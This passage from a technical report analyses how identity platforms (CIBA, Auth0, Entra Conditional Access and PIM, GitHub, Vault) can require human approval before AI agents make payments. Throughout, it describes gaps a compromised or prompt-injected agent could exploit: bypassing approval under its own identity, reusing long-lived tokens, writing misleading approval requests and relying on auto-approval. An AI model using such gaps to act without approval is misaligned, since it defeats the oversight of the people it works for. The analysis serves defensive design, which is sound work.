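    approver's identity, taken from the provider's signed token
    the exact text shown to the approver
    time of approval and time of expiry
    used or unused
```

The software has to write each proposal in a fixed format before calculating the digest. Otherwise, one program might write the amount as 48000 and another as 48000.00, and the digests would differ even though the payment was the same. The software should also generate the text shown to the manager from the same proposal.

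A Microsoft (2026) sample for incident reports similarly separates the proposal from the action. When the model calls the tool for creating an incident, the software records the proposed title, summary and severity, together with the session and the requester, under a new action ID. It then returns a preview without passing the call to the incident system. An approval can then refer to that ID. If the model changes the severity, it has to make another proposal with a new ID, which the old approval doesn't cover.

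An approval should also work only once. Under CIBA, the software can exchange the `auth_req_id` for tokens only once, but it can then use the access token repeatedly until it expires. If the agent sent the $48,000 twice in two minutes, both payments would match the approved details. The payment service therefore has to mark the approval as used before it sends the money, in a single database operation that two simultaneous requests can't both complete.

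Refresh tokens could undo the limit. A refresh token lets software obtain new access tokens without involving the user again, and the specification's example of a successful reply contains one. Refresh tokens are convenient for an app that reads someone's calendar every day, but one issued to the payment agent could turn the manager's single approval into a standing permission, so the provider should not issue one.

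Developers also have to set one time limit for the manager to answer and another for the agent to use the token afterwards. Both are 120 seconds in the specification's examples. A company might reasonably give the manager a day to answer but the agent only a minute to pay, since the supplier's details could change before the payment. To make a stolen token less useful, the provider can bind it to a cryptographic key held by the agent's software. The payment service will then reject the token from anyone without the key.

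The company needs to keep evidence of both the request and the answer for an auditor. CIBA lets the software sign its entire request, including a unique ID and an expiry time, so the provider can later prove what the software asked for. The ID token identifies who answered. Neither shows what appeared on the manager's phone, so the provider also has to log the displayed text. Without that log, a system built on CIBA could fail Bertram's third test.

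### Auth0's implementation

Auth0, an identity company, sells a version of this process for AI agents. Its documentation describes CIBA with optional `authorization_details`, which the provider shows to the approver. Auth0 sends requests to its Guardian phone app by default. Customers can turn on email as a paid extra, although Auth0 considers it less secure because of phishing. The documentation page's introduction mentions text messages, but its list of currently available channels doesn't include them.

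A tutorial by Auth0 (2025) shows how the parts work together in an agent for zoo staff. Any employee can report an emergency, but only an emergency coordinator can authorise the protocol that closes the zoo. When the agent calls the emergency tool, Auth0 sends a notification to the coordinator's phone. If the coordinator approves, the agent's software receives a token with the permission `emergency:start` and presents the token to the zoo's service.

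The tutorial gets several things right. The service requires that permission, and only the coordinator has it, so an ordinary employee's token won't work. The coordinator's ID is in the software's settings, where the model can't change it. The token stays in the Python code, so text planted in a prompt can't make the model reveal it.

The message to the coordinator is the weak part. The tutorial describes a notification that gives details of the emergency, but the code always sends "Emergency protocol triggered", so a coordinator couldn't tell an escaped lion from a false alarm without calling someone. A finance manager would have even less information to act on with a message like that. Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents* has a better example, where the code builds the message from one of the tool's arguments. The approver then sees something specific, but the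 token still permits everything in its scope unless the developer adds `authorization_details`.

The same article argues that a compromised agent can't carry out sensitive actions without explicit human approval. This holds in the zoo, because the service refuses every call without the coordinator's permission. It would not hold for a payment agent that also had an API key the bank accepted. A compromised agent can also keep asking for approval, with a misleading description each time.

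These descriptions come from the product's own vendor and don't show how many companies use it to approve agents' actions. But the underlying standard, CIBA, is well established. Ping Identity's *Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication* documents support for it in PingOne, the company's cloud service. The OpenID Foundation's *Financial-grade API* adapts CIBA for financial services, where someone might use it to authorise a payment at a fuel station.

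### What a hardware key or fingerprint adds

CIBA leaves the method of authentication to the identity provider. One provider might accept a tap on an unlocked phone, while another asks for a password. The agent's software can request a particular strength of authentication through a field called `acr_values`, and the ID token can record the strength the provider used. For a large payment, the payment service should check this record, because requesting a strength doesn't guarantee that the provider used it.

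A hardware security key is a small device that holds a private cryptographic key and never releases it. To check the person, the provider sends a new random value. After someone touches the device, it signs the value, and the provider verifies the signature. An attacker can't reuse an earlier signature because the random value changes each time, and a remote attacker can't touch the device to get a new one.

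Touching the key doesn't identify the person, since a colleague could have borrowed it. Requiring a PIN or a fingerprint makes a borrowed key harder to use. On most phones and laptops, the fingerprint or face scan unlocks a private key stored in the device, which then signs the provider's random value. The provider receives the signature but not the fingerprint or face scan.

Yubico has described a design that combines its hardware keys with products from IBM and Auth0. It published the account, co-written by Naveen Kaul of IBM Consulting, ahead of a security conference in March 2026. In the design, an IBM watsonx agent proposes an action, and a "consent engine" checks it against the company's policy. Routine actions go ahead. For a high-risk action, such as a $500,000 transfer to a named vendor, Auth0 sends a CIBA request containing the details, and the approver confirms it by tapping a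 YubiKey.

The tap probably falls short of the "non-repudiation" that Kaul claims for it, meaning proof that a specific, verified person authorised the action. In an ordinary login, the key signs a random value and information about the website, but not the payment. The signature shows that the key was used in a login at a certain moment, and the company still depends on Auth0's records to connect that login to the $500,000. A provider could strengthen the link by deriving the signed value from the payment's digest. The approver would still have to trust the phone or computer that displays the payment, because a YubiKey has no screen.

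The tap also provides no evidence of judgement. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command shown to them, and a hardware key would have confirmed their identities without changing their answers. A tap might make people pause, since it takes more effort than a click, but Kaul offers no data on this and doesn't name a customer that uses the combined system. Auth0's approval service and Yubico's keys are both on sale, so a company could assemble something similar, but the joint design is best read as a proposal from three companies with products to sell.

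### The token belongs to the manager

CIBA authenticates a person, and the access token it produces normally has that person as its subject. So when the finance manager approves the payment, the agent receives a form of delegated access, limited by the token.

When an approval works by delegation, the manager needs personal permission to make the payment, or the provider has nothing to delegate. This can conflict with how finance departments divide work, because some companies deliberately let managers approve payments without being able to start them. To support this, the payment service would need a separate permission to approve payments that doesn't let its holder make them directly.

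Payments that need two signatures also require extra work, because each CIBA request identifies exactly one person. The software has to make two requests, and the payment service has to check that both approvals are for the same payment and come from different people. The standard also provides no way to ask whichever member of the finance team is free, so the company's own software has to choose somebody and try another person if the first doesn't answer.

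The more serious limit is that the agent can bypass CIBA by using its own identity. If an administrator has already given the agent permission to pay suppliers under application access, its software can request a token for the agent identity in the usual way and send the $48,000 without contacting the manager. CIBA does not prevent this, because it runs only when the software starts it and does not by itself put a condition on the agent's token.

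The approval is compulsory only if the administrator removes the payment permission from the agent identity and the payment service refuses any payment without an approved token. A company can arrange this for a payment service it runs itself, but it has much less control over an outside bank or software supplier, which may accept the agent's ordinary token or an API key and have no way to check for the manager's approval.

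## Why can an identity platform challenge a person but only block a workload?

To stop an agent from bypassing CIBA, the identity platform could withhold the token for the agent's own identity until the finance manager approves. This would work even with an outside bank that has no approval feature, provided the bank accepts only the platform's tokens. But Entra's policy engine, Conditional Access, had no documented way to do this before Microsoft announced changes in October and November 2026.

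### What a policy could demand

Administrators write Microsoft's Conditional Access policies as if-then rules that specify who is asking, which service they want and under what conditions. For a person, the administrator can block access or attach a grant control, a requirement the person must meet first, such as completing multifactor authentication or using a device the company manages.

The May 2026 version of Microsoft's *Conditional Access for workload identities* lists only one grant control for programs, "Block access". The administrator can choose when it applies. For example, a policy might block the company's nightly payment script if its request comes from outside the company's internet addresses, or if Microsoft's risk detection suggests that someone has stolen the script's credentials. In both cases Entra can decide immediately because it already has the information it needs.

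Microsoft applied the same limit to AI agents. *Conditional Access for Agent Identities in Microsoft Entra* (Farooque, 2026), a January post on a Microsoft blog, listed blocking as the only grant control for them. Agents could not use controls such as multifactor authentication, device checks and terms of use because, according to Farooque, they never sign in interactively and so can't respond to a prompt or provide a fingerprint. To admit only vetted agents, an administrator blocks all agents and lists the vetted ones as exceptions.

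An agent can also have a user account, which an administrator creates and links to the agent's identity so that the agent can have a mailbox and join team chats. In June 2026, Microsoft's *Target agent identities in Conditional Access policies* listed a new grant control for these accounts, still in preview, that requires the agent to run on a managed device. Another Microsoft page from the same month still listed blocking as the only option.

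| Identity that receives the token | What a policy could do, apart from letting the request through | Date of the source |
|---|---|---|
| User, including one for whom an agent acts | Block, or require a step such as multifactor authentication | June 2026 |
| Workload identity | Block | May 2026 |
| Agent identity | Block | January and June 2026 |
| Agent's user account | Block | January 2026 |
| Agent's user account | Block, or require a managed device or approved network (preview) | June 2026 |

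A guide for Microsoft's cloud in China, dated 23 November 2026, still tells administrators to use a block policy for agents with their own identities. However, it explains how to build one kind of policy and doesn't list every control.

The device requirement shows that a program can sometimes meet a demand for proof. Some agents operate a Windows desktop in Microsoft's cloud, which can report whether it meets the company's security settings. An agent without such a desktop cannot comply, so Microsoft advises administrators to apply the requirement only to agents that have one. A manager's approval is harder to obtain because no machine already has the manager's answer.

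In June 2026, Entra could also block an agent identity on only one condition, "agent risk", which is Microsoft's estimate of how likely it is that someone has compromised the agent. Microsoft looks for signs such as a sudden rise in sign-ins or attempts to reach unfamiliar services. An agent acting on a forged invoice might show neither sign. It would request its usual token for its usual payment service, and Entra would probably have no reason to block it.

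### A token request at two in the morning

Suppose the $48,000 invoice arrives overnight and the agent needs a token for the payment service. Under application access, the request goes like this:

1. **The software proves which agent it is running.** According to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026), an agent identity has no credentials of its own. It comes from a blueprint, a template that Entra uses to create agent identities, and the blueprint holds the credentials. The software presents one, such as a certificate, and receives an intermediate token. Conditional Access doesn't apply to this exchange.
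2. **The software asks for access to the payment service.** It presents the intermediate token as proof of the agent's identity.
3. **Entra evaluates its policies.** It identifies the agent, finds the policies that cover it and checks its risk level.
4. **Entra answers.** It returns an access token or an error.
5. **The software calls the payment service.** If it received a token, it presents the token with the payment request.

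The request in the second step looks roughly like this:

```text
POST /oauth2/v2.0/token

client_id        = payment-agent
scope            = api://payment-service/.default
grant_type       = client_credentials
client_assertion = (the intermediate token)
```

The `.default` ending makes Entra include every permission that an administrator has given the agent for that service. The agent can't use this field to request permission for a single payment. By default, Microsoft also lets a program obtain a token for a service where it has no permissions, so the service must check the permissions in the token before acting.

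The exchange never passes through a browser, so Entra has no page to show a prompt on and nobody to read it. Entra also prevents agent identities from starting an interactive sign-in. Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a tracker of changes to Microsoft's documentation, records that trying to get consent that way produces the error `AADSTS82014`.

The exchange above uses OAuth 2.0's client credentials grant, in which a program obtains a token with its own credentials. This grant has no standard equivalent of CIBA's `authorization_pending`, which tells the software to wait. Microsoft documents only success and error responses for it. Entra could keep the connection open while the manager reads the request, but not realistically until morning. It could also define a new error that means "ask again later", but existing agents would treat it as an ordinary failure until their developers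 updated them.

Other platforms share this limit. Okta, another large identity company, also issues tokens to programs through the client credentials grant. AWS and Google Cloud use their own methods to give programs short-lived credentials, and those requests also end in a credential or an error. AWS can require multifactor authentication to take on a role, but someone has to supply the code. A company can put an approval process in front of any of these systems, for instance by granting a role just in time, but the ordinary credential request doesn't wait for approval.

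### When a clerk is there to answer

Now suppose a clerk asks the agent to pay the invoice at nine in the morning. The clerk has signed in to the agent's application with only a password, and a policy requires multifactor authentication for the payment service.

The agent's software asks Entra to exchange the clerk's token for one the payment service will accept. Entra refuses with the error `interaction_required` and describes the unmet requirement. Microsoft tells developers to catch this error and pass the description back to the application the clerk is using. The application sends the clerk to Entra, and the clerk completes the login on a phone. The agent's software can then repeat the exchange and get its token.

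Here too, Entra refuses the agent's first request instead of holding it open, and the clerk's application waits. The refusal is temporary only because the clerk can resolve it.

The policy applies to the clerk because the clerk is the subject of the token. Entra Diff records Microsoft's clarification that selecting an agent identity in a policy doesn't cover requests the agent makes on a user's behalf. The same agent may therefore trigger a challenge in the morning, when it acts for the clerk, and face only a block at night, when it acts under its own identity, because separate policies govern the two kinds of access. An administrator who writes a policy for only one kind leaves the other uncovered.

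The difference between a person and a workload is less clear when an agent keeps working after the clerk goes home. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes how an agent can use a refresh token to run in the background under the clerk's identity. If Entra requires another login during the night, the agent can't continue until the clerk returns. Entra can still issue a challenge, but the protocol doesn't ensure that anyone is there to answer it.

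### When a service asks for a better token

The payment service, which has the payment amount, can reject an otherwise valid token and send the software details of what is missing. Microsoft calls this a claims challenge. A claim is a statement in a token, such as who the holder is or how they signed in.

Microsoft's *Developer guide to Conditional Access authentication context* describes how a company can use these challenges for high-value transactions. An authentication context is a label, from `c1` to `c99`, to which an administrator attaches a policy. For example, `c1` might require multifactor authentication. The payment service could then demand `c1` for any payment above $10,000. If the clerk's agent tries to send $48,000 with an ordinary token, the service replies with something like this:

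```text
401 Unauthorized
error  = insufficient_claims
claims = {"access_token":
           {"acrs": {"essential": true, "value": "c1"}}}
```

The `acrs` claim lists the contexts whose requirements the token satisfies. In a real response, the service encodes the `claims` text to fit in a header. The application sends the clerk back to Entra with this demand, the clerk completes the extra step, and Entra issues a new token that includes `c1`. The agent's software can then retry the payment.

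The service and the application must both support claims challenges. According to Microsoft's *Claims challenges, claims requests and client capabilities*, an application must declare that it can handle challenges, and some services send them only to applications that have done so. If the agent's software can't handle a challenge, it would probably treat it as a failed payment.

A similar standard, *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (RFC 9470; Bertocci and Campbell, 2023), works across vendors. It defines an error that a service can use to require a stronger login, a more recent one, or both. In its example, an online shop requires a stronger login for purchases above a certain threshold. The shop calculates the threshold itself, so the identity provider doesn't need to know the price or the shop's rules. This division of work would also suit payment approvals.

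But RFC 9470 only lets a service demand a stronger or more recent login. It defines active authentication as a user interacting with the identity provider in response to a prompt. One of the standard's examples requires a login no more than five seconds old, which nearly ties the login to a single request, but logging in still doesn't mean the user has agreed to the payment.

Under the standard, if a login can't meet the demand, the identity provider should return an error instead of issuing another token that the service will reject. This prevents an endless loop, but an agent working unattended would receive only the error.

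### What an agent could do with a challenge

Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about whether authentication contexts work for programs acting under their own identities. The developer guide says they don't, while the page on workload identities lists them among the ways an administrator can block programs. The guide appears to be older, which may explain the difference.

A Microsoft research prototype does send such challenges to agents. Microsoft's *Conditional Access (CA)*, a set of project notes last updated on 20 March 2026, describes experiments with SPIFFE, an open standard for giving software verifiable identities. The notes are reference material for Claude Code to use when working on the project. They mix descriptions of Entra's features with simulated parts and plans, so they aren't evidence that customers could use the whole system.

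In the prototype, a small program called a sidecar runs beside a service and checks each request. An administrator might require context `c1` for requests to a sensitive part of the service. If an agent's token lacks it, the sidecar rejects the request and names the missing context. The agent's authentication library is then supposed to obtain a token with that context, following the pattern already used for people.

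But the agent's software has little to offer except the same request again. What happens next depends on the policy:

- **No policy applies to `c1`.** Entra may include the context in the new token, because there is no requirement left to meet. The agent passes without anyone having approved the payment.
- **A policy blocks agents only when their risk is high.** If the agent's risk is low, Entra can issue the token. This confirms something that Entra could check without asking anyone.
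- **A policy blocks this agent.** Entra refuses again, and further attempts make no difference until an administrator changes the policy.

The agent's software could instead obtain a token through CIBA, but that token would belong to the finance manager and wouldn't satisfy the challenge to the agent's own identity. To satisfy that challenge, the agent's token would need a trustworthy claim that somebody else had approved the action, and Entra would need a way to obtain that approval before issuing the token.

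Better error messages could solve part of the problem. *OAuth 2.0 Insufficient Claims Challenge* (McGuinness, 2026) proposed a standard way for a service or an identity provider to list the claims that a credential lacks, mainly facts such as an email address or department. It also separated retries that software can make alone from those that may need a person, including CIBA requests. It was an individual's draft, due to expire on 28 November 2026, and the Internet Engineering Task Force had not adopted it as a standard.

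### One token, many payments

Even if Entra could withhold the agent's token until the finance manager approved, that approval could cover far more than one payment. In Microsoft's example, a program's token lasts 3,599 seconds, or about an hour. Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) gives a typical lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes. An agent that pays an invoice every two minutes could make about 30 payments with an hour-long token.

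If the manager released such a token for the $48,000 invoice, the agent could use it for the other 29 payments without contacting Entra again. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) explains that the service normally checks each token itself.

Shorter-lived tokens would reduce the number of payments but wouldn't limit the agent to one, since software can send many requests in a minute. They would also lead to more prompts if each token needed approval. To address this problem for people's logins, Bertocci and Campbell suggest that software keep an ordinary token for routine requests and use a stricter one only where a service demands it. The payment agent could check the status of old payments with the ordinary token and send money with the stricter one.

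Microsoft's continuous access evaluation is a partial solution for tokens that should stop working early, because it lets a service reject a token before it expires. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, this can happen when an administrator disables or deletes the identity, or when Microsoft detects that the identity is at high risk. The feature can also enforce location and risk policies while a token is in use. According to Office 365 IT Pros, an administrator who suspects misuse can mark a program as compromised, which causes Entra to revoke its access.

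The manager's refusal of a payment isn't one of these events, so an administrator would have to take the much more drastic step of disabling the agent or marking it as compromised. Even that might not stop a payment at once. According to Microsoft's documentation, continuous evaluation for workloads covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, the company's interface to Microsoft 365 and other data, so a token for a separate payment service could remain valid until it expired.

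Because continuous evaluation lets a service reject a token after one of these events, Microsoft allows token lifetimes of up to 28 hours, compared with a default of one hour for applications that don't support the feature. The SPIFFE notes give 24 hours for workloads. Long lifetimes make sense for cutting off a compromised program, because routine work continues without frequent renewals. But they make approval at issuance even less precise, since a 24-hour token could cover 720 payments at a rate of one every two minutes.

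The SPIFFE prototype reduces this problem by also checking each request at the sidecar. According to the notes, an emergency block there takes effect on existing sessions within 30 to 60 seconds. A check there could also examine the payment's details. But the company would have to install and maintain one in front of every service that matters, and it might not be able to do that at an outside bank.

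Conditional Access also doesn't cover every program that gets its tokens from Entra. Its policies for workloads exclude outside suppliers' applications and those registered for use by several organisations. They also can't directly target managed identities, which are workload identities whose credentials Microsoft's Azure cloud creates and manages so that developers never have to store a secret. Continuous evaluation doesn't support managed identities either, although Microsoft's *Agent autonomous app OAuth flow* recommends them as part of a safer way for agents to authenticate. Microsoft suggests including them in access reviews, in which people periodically check whether an identity still needs its permissions.

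Policy still applies to an agent identity that authenticates with a managed identity, because the agent identity is the subject of the final token. But the policy no longer applies if a developer runs the same agent directly under a managed identity. Two copies of the payment agent could have identical code and pay from the same account, one running under an agent identity and the other under a managed identity. An emergency policy that blocked all agent identities would stop only the first copy from getting new tokens.

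## Are identity platforms starting to require human approval for non-human identities?

Microsoft has started to require human approval, though only for AI agents and so far mostly in preview. In October 2026 it announced a version of Conditional Access that can hold an agent's riskier actions until a person approves them. In November it extended its system of temporary roles, which already supports human approval, to agents. The November change could make the payment agent wait for approval before it gets permission to send money. But once it had that permission, it could send the $48,000 payment and any others without further approval.

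For years, developers have been able to make ordinary programs wait for a person's approval, but mostly through deployment tools and secrets managers rather than identity platforms.

### What Microsoft announced in October

*Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed* (Abdo, 2026) introduced the controls on 19 October as part of Microsoft 365 E7, a business subscription, and Project Perception, a system of security agents. The title compares agents to insiders, people whose legitimate access lets them do harm. Nine days earlier, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had urged companies to keep their safeguards outside the model. *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) quotes him as writing that the most trustworthy system would be "the one that enables us to trust the model the least". An identity platform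 is outside the model, so it is a natural place for such a safeguard.

Two of the new controls work together. Dynamic Agent Risk gives each agent a score, which rises when the agent's behaviour drifts from what its user or organisation intended. Microsoft's identity, endpoint, cloud and network tools supply the evidence. Dynamic Conditional Access then restricts the agent according to the score. Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) and Riley describe these responses:

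- removing the agent's ability to change anything, while it can still read
- narrowing the data, resources and network paths it can use
- shortening or ending its temporary access
- holding higher-impact actions until a verified person approves them
- isolating or stopping the software that runs the agent

Both accounts present the responses roughly as successive steps, in which the agent first loses write access, then needs approval, and is finally shut down. That order makes little sense for a payment agent, because it can't make payments without write access, so the manager has nothing to approve. The responses are easier to understand as options that a company chooses from when it sets its policy.

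Software will apply some of them without waiting for a person's approval. According to Riley, Microsoft's "Guardian Agents" investigate when a score changes and can recommend containment or carry it out, while people keep control of the policies and approval rules. It is reasonable to automate removing access more freely than granting it, because a false alarm delays payments to some suppliers but doesn't send money to a thief.

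### Who would approve, and what would wait

Riley describes the approval only as "verified human approval", which could come from the agent's sponsor, a security administrator or the finance manager. They would know different things about an invoice. A security administrator could judge whether the agent's sign-ins looked normal, but probably not whether Northgate Paper had really changed banks.

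It is also unclear where Microsoft would hold the action. An ordinary token request contains no payee or amount, so Conditional Access couldn't identify the $48,000 payment from the request alone. Microsoft may intend to stop the action elsewhere, since the announced controls also cover networks and the software that runs the agent. A gateway on the company's network could inspect the payment request itself. Entra could instead withhold the token for the whole payment service whenever the agent's risk was high. That would be simpler, but the manager would then be deciding whether to trust the agent for the next hour or so rather than whether to pay this invoice.

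In either case, the approval depends on the risk score. A company that wants a person to check every payment above $1,000 needs the approval step even when the agent behaves normally, because a forged invoice may not raise the score.

The controls apply to agents. Microsoft is extending its agent identities to programs on employees' computers, where its tools can now find 60 types of agent, including Claude Code and Codex. The controls would cover the accounts-payable agent if it had an agent identity. The nightly payment script is not an agent, and nothing in the announcement suggests that Dynamic Conditional Access would hold its requests.

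Few customers could use the controls when Microsoft announced them. Digital Matters cites a GeekWire report, *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (Bishop, 2026), as saying that they were in private preview, with broader availability planned for Ignite, Microsoft's conference of 17–20 November. Microsoft itself had given no date. According to Digital Matters, customers need either the E7 subscription, at $99 per user per month, or an Agent 365 add-on combined with the security product Defender for Endpoint Plan 2.

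Microsoft presented the controls again on 5 November in a monthly update, *What's new in Microsoft Security* (Rayani, 2026). On the morning Ignite opened, however, *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works* (Bradley, 2026) still described human approval as the intended behaviour. Bradley, a technical architect who writes about Entra, had found a related new page in Entra's administration site, but said that the page alone didn't demonstrate the whole process. A company should therefore look for the approval option in its own policies before relying on it.

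### Temporary roles for agents

Privileged Identity Management (PIM) is the part of Entra that gives people powerful roles when they need them and for a limited time, which is called just-in-time access. An administrator makes an engineer "eligible" for a role, but the engineer has none of its permissions until they activate it. An administrator can require another person to approve each activation.

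In its Ignite announcements of 17 November, Microsoft (2026) said it had extended PIM to AI agents, in preview. This is a change from its earlier Azure documentation, which said that administrators couldn't make applications or managed identities eligible for roles because programs can't perform the activation steps. The same reasoning left Conditional Access with only one control for programs, which is to block them.

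The Ignite preview also extends PIM to application roles, which are permissions that an application defines, such as "send supplier payments" in the company's payment service. Microsoft (2026) listed this extension as a public preview in its Entra update of 3 December. This matters for the payment agent because a role for administering Entra or Azure wouldn't let it pay invoices.

Another addition, "PIM-only mode", enforces policies on how administrators assign roles. If it prevents them from granting roles outside PIM, it would close a gap, since an agent with a permanent payment role never needs to activate a temporary one.

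### An agent's request for a payment role

Suppose the company removes the agent's permanent permission to pay and makes it eligible for the payment role. At eight in the morning, the agent requests the role so it can settle twelve invoices.

PIM can consult the company's own software before it grants a role. The company builds a small web service, called a custom extension, that receives the details of each request and returns a decision. Microsoft's *Configure custom extensions for Privileged Identity Management role activation (Preview)* explains the process for people who activate roles, and its sample request for an Azure resource gives the requester's type as "User". If agents' requests follow the same path, the payment agent's would go like this:

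1. **The agent's software submits the request.** It identifies the agent and the role, and gives a justification and a duration. It can include a ticket number and extra fields that the company has defined, such as a cost centre.
2. **The company's pre-approval check runs.** The extension might confirm with the accounting system that unpaid invoices are due today. It can deny the request, pass it to a human approver, or approve it automatically.
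3. **A person decides.** PIM notifies the approvers that an administrator has chosen for the role.
4. **The company's post-approval check runs.** This can catch anything that changed while the request waited, or start another approval process.
5. **PIM grants the role.** The agent's software can then request a token that includes the payment permission.
6. **The role expires.** The agent has to make a new request the next day.

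A company can use either check, both or neither. Only the earlier check can skip the human approver, and only the later one can postpone its decision.

| Extension's answer | Before human approval | After human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | The request goes through PIM's normal process, including any human approval | PIM grants the role |
| Auto-approved | PIM skips human approval | Not available |
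| Denied | PIM blocks the request | PIM blocks the request |
| Deferred | Not available | The request waits until the extension sends a final decision |

In PIM's established process for people, approvers have 24 hours to answer, and administrators can't change that limit. If nobody answers, the requester has to apply again. If an invoice arrives on a Friday evening and the agent asks for approval immediately, the request could expire before the finance manager is back at work, so the agent's software should wait until Monday to ask.

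PIM doesn't let approvers approve their own requests, and it doesn't let service principals, Entra's term for the identities that programs use, approve any requests. The second rule matters more once agents can make requests, because it would stop a company from having one agent approve another's request for a role. But the rule may not cover agents that also have user accounts, which are not service principals, so administrators should keep those accounts out of approver groups.

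### How the human can drop out

Even with the ban on software approvers, a request can be approved without a person seeing it. The company's own code can auto-approve the request, and PIM then skips the manual step. In Microsoft's example, an on-call engineer gets a role without delay during a severe incident.

Companies will probably use this option heavily for agents. Microsoft (2026) reports that organisations registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 between its launch in May and mid-November. If only 1% of them requested one role a day, people would have to answer 500,000 requests daily. Reviewers quickly stop paying attention, so it would be sensible to automatically approve roles that only read data and keep human approval for roles that move money. An auditor would then need to check the extension's code as well as the list of approvers.

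A setting called audit mode can also weaken the process. In this mode, PIM calls the extension and records its response, but doesn't enforce a denial and ignores a failed call. This is useful for testing a new check on real requests, but if someone forgets to turn it off, PIM will keep logging denials without blocking the requests.

The deferred answer is more promising. PIM marks the request as pending and withholds the role until the extension reports a decision. This resembles the `authorization_pending` answer in CIBA, and ordinary token requests from programs have no equivalent. Microsoft's example is a request that waits for a board to approve a change. The payment company could have a security administrator approve the agent's role in PIM, then use the extension to ask the finance manager through the accounting system. PIM accepts the final decision only from the application registered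 for that extension, and the extension can't defer again.

Microsoft had made custom extensions generally available by 3 December, though the documentation for its cloud in China still labels them a preview. The extensions require an Entra ID Governance or Entra Suite licence.

### A grant for a period, not for a payment

In Microsoft's sample request, the role lasts eight hours. If the payment agent held its role for that long and paid an invoice every two minutes, it would make 240 payments on one approval. If a forged invoice arrived during that time, the agent could pay it without further approval.

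The company could add a field for the invoice number, so the manager would know the agent wanted the role for invoice 1182. Like CIBA's short message, the number would help the manager decide, but it wouldn't restrict what the agent's software could pay. The agent's software also supplies the justification, so text planted in an invoice could influence what the manager reads.

Access might even outlast the role, because a token issued one minute before the role expired could still carry the payment permission for about another hour, unless Microsoft has added a way to cancel the token or the service checks the role again.

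Temporary roles still remove a good deal of risk. An agent with an eight-hour role has no permission to make payments during the other 16 hours of the day. An attacker who took control of it during those hours would have to request the role and wait, and the request might alert someone. The $48,000 payment needs a separate checkpoint in the agent's framework or at the payment service, but that checkpoint would matter only while the role was active.

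PIM's new coverage may not extend to ordinary workload identities. Microsoft's summary of the November change lists users, resources and AI agents. The nightly payment script is none of these, although it may have the same access to the bank account. Entra generally lets administrators assign application roles to programs as well as people, so support for scripts would be a natural next step. Until Microsoft confirms that support, a company should assume that the script keeps its permanent permission.

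### Access that ends with the task

Dynamic Permissions, which Microsoft also announced on 19 October, would limit the agent more tightly. As Bradley describes the announcement, an agent starts with no authority or the minimum it needs, then receives permissions for an approved task that expire when the task ends. An agent that checks expense claims might be able to read a claim but not approve its payment. Company-wide limits would also stop an agent from gaining authority that its user lacks.

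If this worked as described, the payment agent could receive permission to pay invoice 1182 and lose that permission once the payment went through. Granting it would be much closer to approving a single payment than granting an eight-hour role is. But the system would have to detect when the task was finished, and the payment service would have to accept a permission that applied to only one invoice.

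In an early test on 17 November, Bradley found a more modest feature, a preview in Entra's administration site that looks for excessive permissions an agent already has. An administrator groups resources, such as applications, into a catalogue and turns on "permission remediation", and Entra lists the problems it detects. Removing surplus access is useful, but it happens after somebody has granted it, whereas the announced design would grant very little to begin with.

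Many resources didn't work with it. Bradley found one group in the catalogue marked "Not applicable" and some applications marked "Unable to check". An empty list of problems can mean that Entra hasn't examined the resource, so Bradley advises administrators to check each resource's status before including it in a trial. Bradley expected the experience to lead to "a complete lack of uptake", especially if Microsoft put the feature behind an expensive licence. This was one person's test in a developer account on the first day of Ignite, and Microsoft may have added support for more resources since.

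The preview also lets administrators define pairs of roles that one identity must not hold together. In Bradley's example, a company might allow a payment agent to create invoices or approve payments, but not both. The company could use a separate agent for each job, which would stop a single compromised agent from inventing a bill and paying it. This wouldn't add human judgement, though, and a forged invoice that fooled the first agent could also fool the second.

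### Programs that already wait for people

Since December 2020, GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, has let teams require human approval before an automated job runs. A job is a script that GitHub runs, for example to install a new version of a company's payment software. The team can assign the job to a protected environment, such as "production", and name up to six people or groups as required reviewers. GitHub doesn't start the job or release the environment's stored passwords and keys until one of them approves. If nobody approves within 30 days, the job fails.

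GitHub's checkpoint can also control access to an identity platform. A running job can obtain a signed token from GitHub that identifies its environment, and Entra, AWS and Google Cloud can exchange that token for their own short-lived credentials. If the company configures its cloud to accept only jobs from the "production" environment, a person must approve a job before it can get a cloud credential. The platform still only grants or refuses the credential, because the job waits for approval at GitHub before contacting the platform.

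A script with a reviewer's personal access token could still approve the job through GitHub's API. Administrators can also bypass the approval rule unless the team turns that option off. Private repositories, where a company would normally keep its payment code, need GitHub's Enterprise plan to use required reviewers.

GitHub's method suits ordinary software better than agents. A reviewer who approves a job can read the exact version of the script it will run, and the script will mostly behave as written. The accounts-payable agent might run the same code every night and still act differently depending on the invoices it reads. A reviewer who approved its job would be letting it run that night without knowing which suppliers it would pay.

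HashiCorp's Vault, a system for storing and issuing passwords and keys, puts the checkpoint closer to the credential. Its enterprise version has had a feature called control groups since 2018. An administrator could require the finance manager's approval before anyone reads the bank's API key with a policy like this:

```text
path "payments/bank-key" {
  capabilities = ["read"]
  control_group = {
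    factor "finance" {
      identity {
        group_names = ["finance-managers"]
        approvals   = 1
      }
    }
  }
}
```

When the payment agent's software requests the key, Vault instead returns a temporary "wrapping token" and an identifier for the request. The software sends the identifier to the manager, who logs in to Vault and authorises the request. The software can exchange the wrapping token for the key only after this authorisation. Software has to be written to handle this reply, but the design shows that a system can leave a request pending, rather than immediately grant or refuse it, without keeping a connection open.

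The approval covers the release of the key, which may work for months. After one approval, the agent's software could keep a copy and use it without further approval. Vault can limit the damage by issuing short-lived credentials for some systems, such as databases, but the company would have much weaker protection if its bank offered only a permanent API key. Vault also doesn't require approvers to be human. Its groups can contain programs' identities, so the administrator has to keep those out of `finance-managers`.

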